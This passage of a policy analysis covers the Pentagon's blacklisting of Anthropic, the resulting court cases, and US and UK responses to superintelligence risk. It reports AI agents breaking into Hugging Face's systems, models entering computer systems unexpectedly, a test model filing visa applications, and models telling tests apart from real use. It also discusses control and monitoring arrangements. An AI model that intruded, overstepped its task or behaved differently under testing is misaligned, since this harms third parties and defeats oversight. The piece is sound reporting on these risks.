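In the statements the Journal printed, officials did not dispute the findings. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called xAI one of America's "national champion" AI companies and said the department looked forward to adding Grok to GenAI.mil. Gruenbaum said his agency had rigorously evaluated Grok and followed established procedures, and that it would keep Grok "on schedule".

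The department had a more practical reason for its agreement with xAI, which had accepted "all lawful use" as a contract term when Anthropic had not. At the time, Google and OpenAI had approval only for unclassified work, so a break with Anthropic, its main supplier, would have left the Pentagon short of models for its secret networks. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive the day after Axios reported the Grok agreement, and having another supplier ready probably strengthened his position.

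People familiar with the discussions told the Journal that US officials had found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is helpful in war games. But Gregory Allen, who once worked on the Pentagon's AI strategy, did not think Grok and Claude were "peers in performance" across everything the military needed.

Senator Elizabeth Warren sent Hegseth ten questions in a letter dated 15 March and asked for answers by the end of the month. She wanted to see the agreement with xAI and to know whether the department had tested Grok, whether xAI had to fix the problems found in the reviews, and what would prevent mistakes in choosing targets.

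On 31 August the Pentagon made Grok and a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT available on GenAI.mil for unclassified work. NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* reports that more than 1.7 million people had used the platform since it opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. An official told NOTUS that tools on the platform are certified to handle sensitive unclassified information. That certification concerns data security, so it does not answer Warren's questions about data poisoning or targeting errors. In May the department had announced plans to put commercial models on its classified networks, partly to help people make decisions in combat.

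Until then, few federal agencies had chosen Grok. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) found Grok in three of more than 400 documented federal uses of AI in 2025, according to The American Bazaar. Low use had limited the harm that Grok's faults could do, but the August roll-out made it available to three million people.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

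Anthropic had supplied Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, and in it Judge Lin separates the undisputed facts from each side's claims. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The contracts allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and take part in offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons would attack without a person making the decision.

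In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research.

Amodei's warning about autonomous weapons was technical. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He based this judgement on Anthropic's understanding of the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The objection might lapse as models improved.

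Anthropic's objection to surveillance was mainly legal and political, though it was also partly technical, because the company thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible. For example, officials can already buy or gather many scattered records about a person, but the labour needed to combine them has been a practical limit. A model that combines them with little labour could change what officials can learn from a lawful search, without any change in the law.

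Anthropic's warning about weapons is more credible because the company knew its model better than the Pentagon did and was risking a contract worth up to $200 million. But it markets itself as taking safety seriously, so a public stand had some commercial value. Michael later accused it of using the negotiations for "public relations". The Pentagon tests each Claude model before using it, so it could have checked the claim about reliability itself.

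Hegseth did not dispute the claim when he met Amodei on 24 February. He said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but added that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms, although his January memo had allowed until early July to put them into contracts. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply essential goods. These threats conflicted, because the first treated Claude as a danger to the military and the second treated it as essential.

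### The argument against a supplier's veto

The government's main argument was that a company should not decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. Todd Blanche, then acting Attorney General, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, said in an institute statement that a supplier cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, a power they do not have over Anthropic.

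Michael gave the government especially useful evidence when he testified that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction. No commander could accept that in the middle of an attack. Even a clearly written restriction leaves room for argument, for instance over how many people an agency must watch before surveillance becomes "mass". The military would not want a supplier to settle such a question during an operation.

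Michael also cited the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the raid, and Michael wrote that this made him wonder whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Before the government took action, Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

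The veto argument is a good reason not to sign a contract with such restrictions, but a weaker reason to punish the company that proposed them, because the Pentagon could buy from someone else and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The restrictions were also only written promises, since Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

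By making the dispute about who should decide, Hegseth also avoided the warning about reliability. A commander can lawfully order a strike that still hits the wrong building because a model misread an image. Truman's advisers had similarly answered the moral objections to the hydrogen bomb more fully than the technical ones.

The Pentagon was less strict with OpenAI. According to NOTUS, their agreement allows lawful uses of OpenAI's models but limits domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and some high-stakes decisions. OpenAI says it can enforce those limits by controlling its own safety systems and running its models through the cloud, which would give it more practical power over military use than Anthropic had. Amodei reportedly told his staff that the arrangement was "safety theater", which would mean the Pentagon gave up little by signing it. But if OpenAI can enforce the limits,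 the Pentagon accepted much of what it had called intolerable from Anthropic.

### Blacklisting Anthropic

Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Amodei said publicly that some uses were beyond what current technology could "safely and reliably do". The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving departments such as Hegseth's up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said no military contractor could do any business with it. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began ending their use of Claude.

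A supply-chain risk usually means the danger that a hostile supplier will sabotage a military system. Michael wrote the government's four-page justification on 2 March, three days after Hegseth's announcement. He argued that Claude was a "black box" that could hide biases or secret means of access, and that Anthropic might disable it during a war. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

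The justification fit poorly with the January memo, in which Hegseth had told his department to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. Michael was now presenting a model's unpredictability as a threat to national security. The two positions are compatible if the danger is deliberate interference by the supplier rather than an accidental fault. But in court the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other black-box model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

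Besides losing a contract, Anthropic faced a full ban that it estimated could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Thirty-eight people who work on AI told the California court that such measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Oppenheimer's 1954 clearance hearing had given government advisers a similar reason to keep quiet. Other AI companies could now see that they might face similar penalties if they told the Pentagon that a model was not ready for a particular use.

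### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases in March. Judge Lin heard one in California and suspended the government's measures within weeks. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other and declined on 8 April to suspend the second designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. The court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

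The final rulings also reached opposite conclusions. The D.C. Circuit appeals court decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main passages.

| | California ruling, 27 August | Appeals ruling, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law dating from 2010 | A supply-chain security law of 2018 |
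| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes | No, a later chance to respond was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

Both courts could be right about the two laws. The older one covers sabotage and malicious changes to a system, and Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would attempt either. She called the government's record "slim" and noted that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic had secret access to installed models. The government also conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with the company.

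The 2018 law also covers "manipulating" a product to deny some of its functions. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be "noble" but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". An installed copy of Claude does not change, but Anthropic shapes every new version through training. The Pentagon could not use systems "trapped in amber".

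This is the strongest version of the government's case, and the January memo adds to it, because a department that wants each new model within 30 days depends constantly on the choices its suppliers make in training. But the same deadline shortens the testing that could reveal a harmful change. The Pentagon could rely less on any supplier's good faith by taking longer to examine each version.

The two courts drew different conclusions about free speech from much the same events. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology the day after Amodei's public statement, and Michael's memo complained about the press. Judge Lin inferred that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals majority reasoned that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The government had pointed out in California that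 Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty. But Anthropic had also worked under its two restrictions for years without penalty, so this history does not show whether its advocacy or its restrictions provoked the ban.

At the hearing in May, two appeals judges had said that AI's unpredictability supported the Pentagon's position. Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. Neither court had to decide the original technical question of whether any model was reliable enough for that use, and it remains unanswered.

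Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception, and thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed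 pro-executive rulings. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, while the California ruling protects Anthropic's business with most of the rest of the government.

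## The White House and warnings about superintelligence, 2025–2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about two uses of an existing model. Many researchers also warn that developers could lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed people at nearly every mental task. Some think this could happen quickly if companies achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human work. In September 2026 President Trump called the danger a hoax, although his officials were already reviewing new models before their release.

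### What the experts agree on

More than 100 experts contributed to the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They judged that AI systems could not yet permanently escape human control but were improving at some skills needed to do so, such as working for long periods without supervision. Models were also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, which made tests less informative. The experts reported wide disagreement about how likely a loss of control was. They made no specific policy recommendations, so in Pielke's terms they acted as science arbiters.

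The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, acted as an issue advocate when it published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern machine learning, and more than 100,000 other people. The statement puts the burden of proof on developers. Because experts disagree so widely, the ban could last indefinitely even if the optimists were right.

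*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Different groups answered differently worded questions about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI causes this outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
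| The chance that it happens because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The chance that future AI causes it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second estimate should be no higher than the first. But its median was twice as high, which suggests the numbers are rough impressions. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. The mean is more useful for a minister who has to average conflicting estimates.

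Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that 78 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least worried were the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn them. The survey predates the rapid progress of 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

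The best-known sceptics accept that AI is important. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They expect the pace at which people and organisations change to limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence.

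Experts therefore broadly agree that the risk deserves attention, but they disagree about how likely it is and what to do about it. A politician could honestly cite serious researchers who put the probability at 1 per cent or at 20 per cent, but would have a much harder time finding any who would call the whole subject a hoax.

### What the companies have at stake

Some of the most prominent warnings come from people who sell AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because companies list even remote risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

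A warning can also help a company's business by making its product sound powerful, and strict rules may burden small rivals more than the large company that asked for them. But a slowdown would also reduce that company's revenue. OpenAI said it would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Jensen Huang, who calls the risks overblown, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies need. His financial interest in avoiding a slowdown is at least as large as Anthropic's in having a reputation for caution.

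Company heads can also override their own staff. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders dismissed internal safety concerns some months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

### From Biden's order to Trump's

President Biden's main order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told a summit in India that the United States rejected global governance of AI, according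 to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

In April the administration gave its own warning when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of Wall Street banks to discuss the cybersecurity risks of Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model. *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) reports that such concerns led some of Trump's allies to propose better ways of giving trusted cybersecurity experts access to such models.

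Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May, and had invited technology executives to watch. He called off the signing a few hours beforehand, telling reporters that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. He added that the order "could have been a blocker", as Mitchell reported in *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had lobbied against it.

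Twelve days later Trump signed a revised version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

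The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. But the order covers only a model's skill at cyberattacks. It would give a developer no reason to show the government a model that was only moderately good at hacking but tended to deceive its users.

Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who once advised a Senate committee, told Binkley and O'Brien that testing the most capable models before release was a "reasonable idea". She also thought slow reviews could greatly harm innovation. The change from 90 days to 30 was a compromise between these concerns, though nobody published an estimate of how many more faults testers would have caught in the extra 60 days.

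### The dispute of September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had also worked for OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026), and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

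On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. His main reasons, quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), were the July attack and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet". He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars or more without guardrails.

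Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the next day that slower development would be worthwhile despite its drawbacks. He wrote that American competitive pressure did not justify recklessness, and asked the government to help with international coordination. He also said he would welcome federal safety rules, but that companies could start work without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Without an exemption, rivals that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law against collusion.

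Trump told reporters that Sunday that he would not downplay concerns about AI, but that "whoever wins AI wins". He blamed "negative forces" for predictions that he said would not come true, as Duster reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On Monday, 14 September, he posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". He compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

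The posts rejected the finding without discussing the evidence for it. They responded more directly to Coxon's warning about human survival than to Amodei's narrower one about the internet. Amodei's claim is easier to check because the period it covers ends in September 2027. But he gave no probability and wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of the attack, not that one would happen, so the absence of an attack by then would not prove him wrong.

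### Divided officials

Trump's officials did not all share his view. Senior officials had met almost daily in recent months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, worked behind the scenes for some oversight. Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the dispute with Anthropic, worried that rules would slow development or protect the leading companies from competition.

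Officials also fought over who would make the decisions. The Commerce Department controls the government's AI testing centre and chip export restrictions, while Kratsios's science office has less legal power but is closer to the President. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) describes the two competing for influence, a claim that a White House spokesperson called "fake news". By then the White House had completed a plan for reviewing some frontier models before release, but had not published it.

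Officials were doing more about the risk than Trump's posts suggested. By early October, the Commerce Department had used its voluntary review process for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The government also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. Trump boasted that his administration had stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The ban shows that officials were willing to stop a particular product, though their quarrel with Anthropic over military uses makes it hard to know how much safety motivated it.

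### The argument about China

Trump's main argument against slowing AI development was that China would overtake the United States. The argument is strongest when the danger is a loss of control, because a system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would threaten Americans too. An American pause might therefore give up the lead and leave much of the danger in place.

Suppose that a pause would lower the probability of disaster from p to q if nobody else built a similar system in the meantime. Let c be the probability that a Chinese developer does build one during the pause, with the original risk p. The pause then prevents an expected loss of

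(1 − c)(p − q)L

and is worth making only if this is more than D, the loss from delay. If p is 5 per cent and q is 1 per cent, a pause that China also observed would lower the risk by 4 percentage points. If c is one half, it would lower the risk by only 2 points. If China is certain to build the system anyway, the pause achieves nothing.

The value of c depends on how long the pause lasts and how far ahead the United States is. Trump said the country was leading "by a lot". If so, it could pause for a few months with little chance that China would catch up, which weakens his argument against a short delay. His argument is stronger against the ban proposed in October 2025, because that ban has no time limit.

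The other question is whether China would carry on alone. Beijing's response to its own scientists' warnings offers some evidence. Several leading Chinese researchers share the Western concerns. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, met Bengio, Hinton and others in Beijing in March 2024. They agreed on a set of "red lines", including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

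The Chinese government has adopted some of this language. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. That September a government-backed committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which lists loss of human control among the dangers. The framework is guidance that companies do not have to follow.

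China's binding AI rules mostly serve purposes other than preventing a loss of control. Since August 2023, it has required providers of chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, largely so that the state can control what their products tell people. China does delay some AI products for reasons it cares about, but there is little sign that it has slowed development of its most capable models for fear of losing control of them. In August 2025 its cabinet set a target for AI agents and devices to reach 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027.

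This record supports Trump's expectation that China would not stop simply because America did, but not the idea that Beijing is indifferent to the danger or would refuse any agreement. In November 2024 Xi agreed with Biden that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This required neither side to give up anything it was known to want, but it shows that the two governments can discuss the subject.

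The best way to find out whether China would accept a limit on AI would be to propose one. Trump had a chance to do so when he met Xi in May 2026, with the heads of American technology companies accompanying him. Instead, his administration has argued against international regulation. Before a meeting of G20 ministers in September, a White House official said the United States would press other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Britain has since proposed an international agreement on human control of AI. McGeorge Bundy similarly complained that nobody found out whether Stalin would have accepted a ban on hydrogen bomb tests.

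An AI agreement would be harder to monitor than the one Bundy had in mind. An aircraft could detect a nuclear explosion from outside Soviet territory, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one doing ordinary work. Inspectors could count advanced chips and check how operators used them, but only if both countries let them in. Slow progress on such checks would be a good reason for the United States to avoid a long unilateral pause, but a poor reason not to seek an agreement.

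### Investment and share prices

Shares slipped on the morning of 14 September because investors feared a slowdown would reduce demand for chips and data centres. Trump saw AI as a way to deliver the economic growth he had promised. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking a combined value of about $3.4 trillion, so a slowdown that permanently cut that value by a tenth would cost their investors about $340 billion. If the worst outcome were an attack on the internet that did $500 billion of damage, the slowdown would have to reduce the probability of that attack by 68 percentage points to justify the cost. If the worst outcome were human extinction, valued at $543.5 trillion as in the earlier study of loss of control, a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points would be enough.

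Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether extinction is a realistic possibility. Someone who is sure it is not can reasonably oppose a costly slowdown, even after the Hugging Face attack, but someone who accepts even the lower figures in the surveys would find it hard to reject a pause because of share prices alone if the pause made AI safer.

Share prices are also a poor measure of what the public would lose. A delay postpones much of a company's profit rather than destroying it, and part of what one company loses may go to its competitors. Prices do not reflect most of the harm that an uncontrolled system could do to people who own no shares. Falling prices matter to a president, especially before an election, because voters notice their savings shrinking. But Binkley and O'Brien report that voters were also worried about AI's effect on jobs and electricity bills, so Trump had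 political reasons both to act and to wait.

### Obsolete rules and the "Trojan horse"

Scott Kupor, a former Silicon Valley investor who runs the government's personnel office, made a more practical objection. He told Curi that the worst thing officials could do was assume "a static set of knowledge" and build rules on it. This is a serious problem because AI changes so fast. For example, a 2023 law covering models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power might miss a later, smaller model that was just as capable.

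The objection applies much less to rules that specify who must do what than to rules that specify a technique or a number. A duty to report a model that breaks into another company's computers would not go out of date when the next model appeared. Trump's June order had already dealt with the problem differently, by letting the head of the National Security Agency set the threshold for a covered frontier model and change it without a new order.

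Vice President JD Vance distrusted the people asking for rules. He said the administration was concerned about AI, but that it felt "a little bit weird" to have so many companies begging for regulation, like "a Trojan horse". Large companies do sometimes use regulation to keep out competitors. If every developer had to spend $50 million a year on safety tests, that would be only 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but it might force a start-up to close.

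Vance's suspicion conflicts with Trump's argument, since rules that drive the leading companies into bankruptcy would not protect them from competition. The suspicion is also more useful for deciding what the rules should be than for judging the risk. For example, the government could exempt small developers or have independent scientists write the tests. The warnings also come from Bengio and many of the researchers in the surveys, who work at universities and would gain little from a rule that protected Anthropic.

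### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far beyond human ability, so an official who promises to promote "super intelligence" may only be referring to AI in general, such as a better chatbot.

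Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to set up. Each company would monitor what its models can do and whether they stay under control, and a separate team within the company would inspect that monitoring. An outside auditor would then assess the results, and independent board members would oversee the whole process. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

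Trump then created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vance, Bessent, Sacks and the defence secretary, so both sides of the September dispute are represented. The task force formally started work on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and how the government should respond.

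After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force began by warning AI companies that late reporting and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government of hacks and other failures. Companies might hesitate to report their faults to Michael, who wrote the case for blacklisting Anthropic. The first meeting did not cover new laws.

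The task force also asked the President's science advisers to study AI risk, including "model control and accountability". This could matter more than the accord, because the law on advisory committees gives the government a year to answer any recommendations the advisers publish.

On 3 December the companies and the task force agreed on dates for the accord's promises. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

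| Part of the accord | What each company agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan and timetable | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checks | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside audit | Hire an auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent committee | 31 January 2027 |

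The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. But the auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably use, and nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. The companies will also choose and pay them. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways". OpenAI's models had done that five months earlier, so this part of the accord at least addresses a known fault.

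Kupor and other officials argue that these arrangements will have legal force. Once an auditor has told a board about a serious fault, a company that hides it from investors may be breaking securities law. This gives directors a strong reason to read the audit. But the law protects investors, and a company could comply by disclosing a danger and carrying on, much as Anthropic did in its prospectus.

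Vinh Nguyen, a former head of AI at the National Security Agency, supports industry self-regulation but thinks the public will not trust six companies to define safety for themselves. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he proposes a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. That authority has thousands of members and an independent board. Nguyen's AI version would also include hospitals, banks and public-interest groups, and a national laboratory would help decide what to test.

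His proposal also does more than the accord to address Vance's concern about a Trojan horse, that large companies would use regulation for their own benefit. Under the accord, the administration has let the six companies set standards for their own industry, at regular meetings that will include no smaller competitors or outside scientists.

### What happened to the government's testers

The government has its own experts who could check the companies' work, at the Commerce Department's testing centre. The centre began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

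The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart and one three-thousandth of what OpenAI was trying to raise in September. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the centre's struggle to keep a leader. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has since run both.

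The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why. By then, OpenAI had urged the government to give the centre more money and support, even though the centre tests OpenAI's products. The request may have been self-interested, since a company may prefer one competent federal tester to many different state rules.

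In October the administration decided to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Information reported the decision, and Reuters summarised its report in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to one of its offices informally.

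Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Kratsios is responsible for promoting American leadership in AI, so he has a reason to prefer good news. NASA's safety staff were in a similar position before the Columbia accident because they depended on the shuttle programme for much of their money. The move also fits a pattern, since the centre had already lost two directors and stopped publishing.

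Supporters argue that a small office within a large department has little influence, and that working closer to the President could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. This is plausible, since the White House and the department had been competing over AI policy for months, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross in the spring to help manage the centre. The Challenger engineers' warning stopped two levels below the head of the shuttle programme, and warnings from testers who report directly to the White House would pass through fewer managers.

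Both readings could prove correct, because a warning may reach the President sooner and the public later or not at all. The halt in publication, which had not ended by early November, is the stronger evidence for the critics, because better coordination does not require secrecy. The centre could protect commercial and security details by leaving them out of its reports, as it had done before. The law that requires a reply to the President's outside advisers does not cover federal employees, so if the centre's staff find a serious fault in a new model, the White House can override their warning without disclosing it.

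## The British government and its AI Security Institute, 2026

Until late 2026 the British government, like the American one, treated AI mainly as a source of economic growth. In January 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, adopted an AI Opportunities Action Plan with 50 recommendations. These included "growth zones" where data centres would get planning permission faster, and a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030. The next month Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration that about 60 countries supported at an AI summit in Paris. Days later, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and told it to concentrate on crime and national security rather than subjects such as bias.

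These decisions brought Britain closer to Washington, but they did not end its work on dangerous AI. Officials complained that the Paris declaration was vague about global governance and did not address national security enough, and AISI kept testing what the leading models could do in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. But Labour had also promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 manifesto, which Ritchie quotes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. More than two years after winning the election, the party had not passed such a law.

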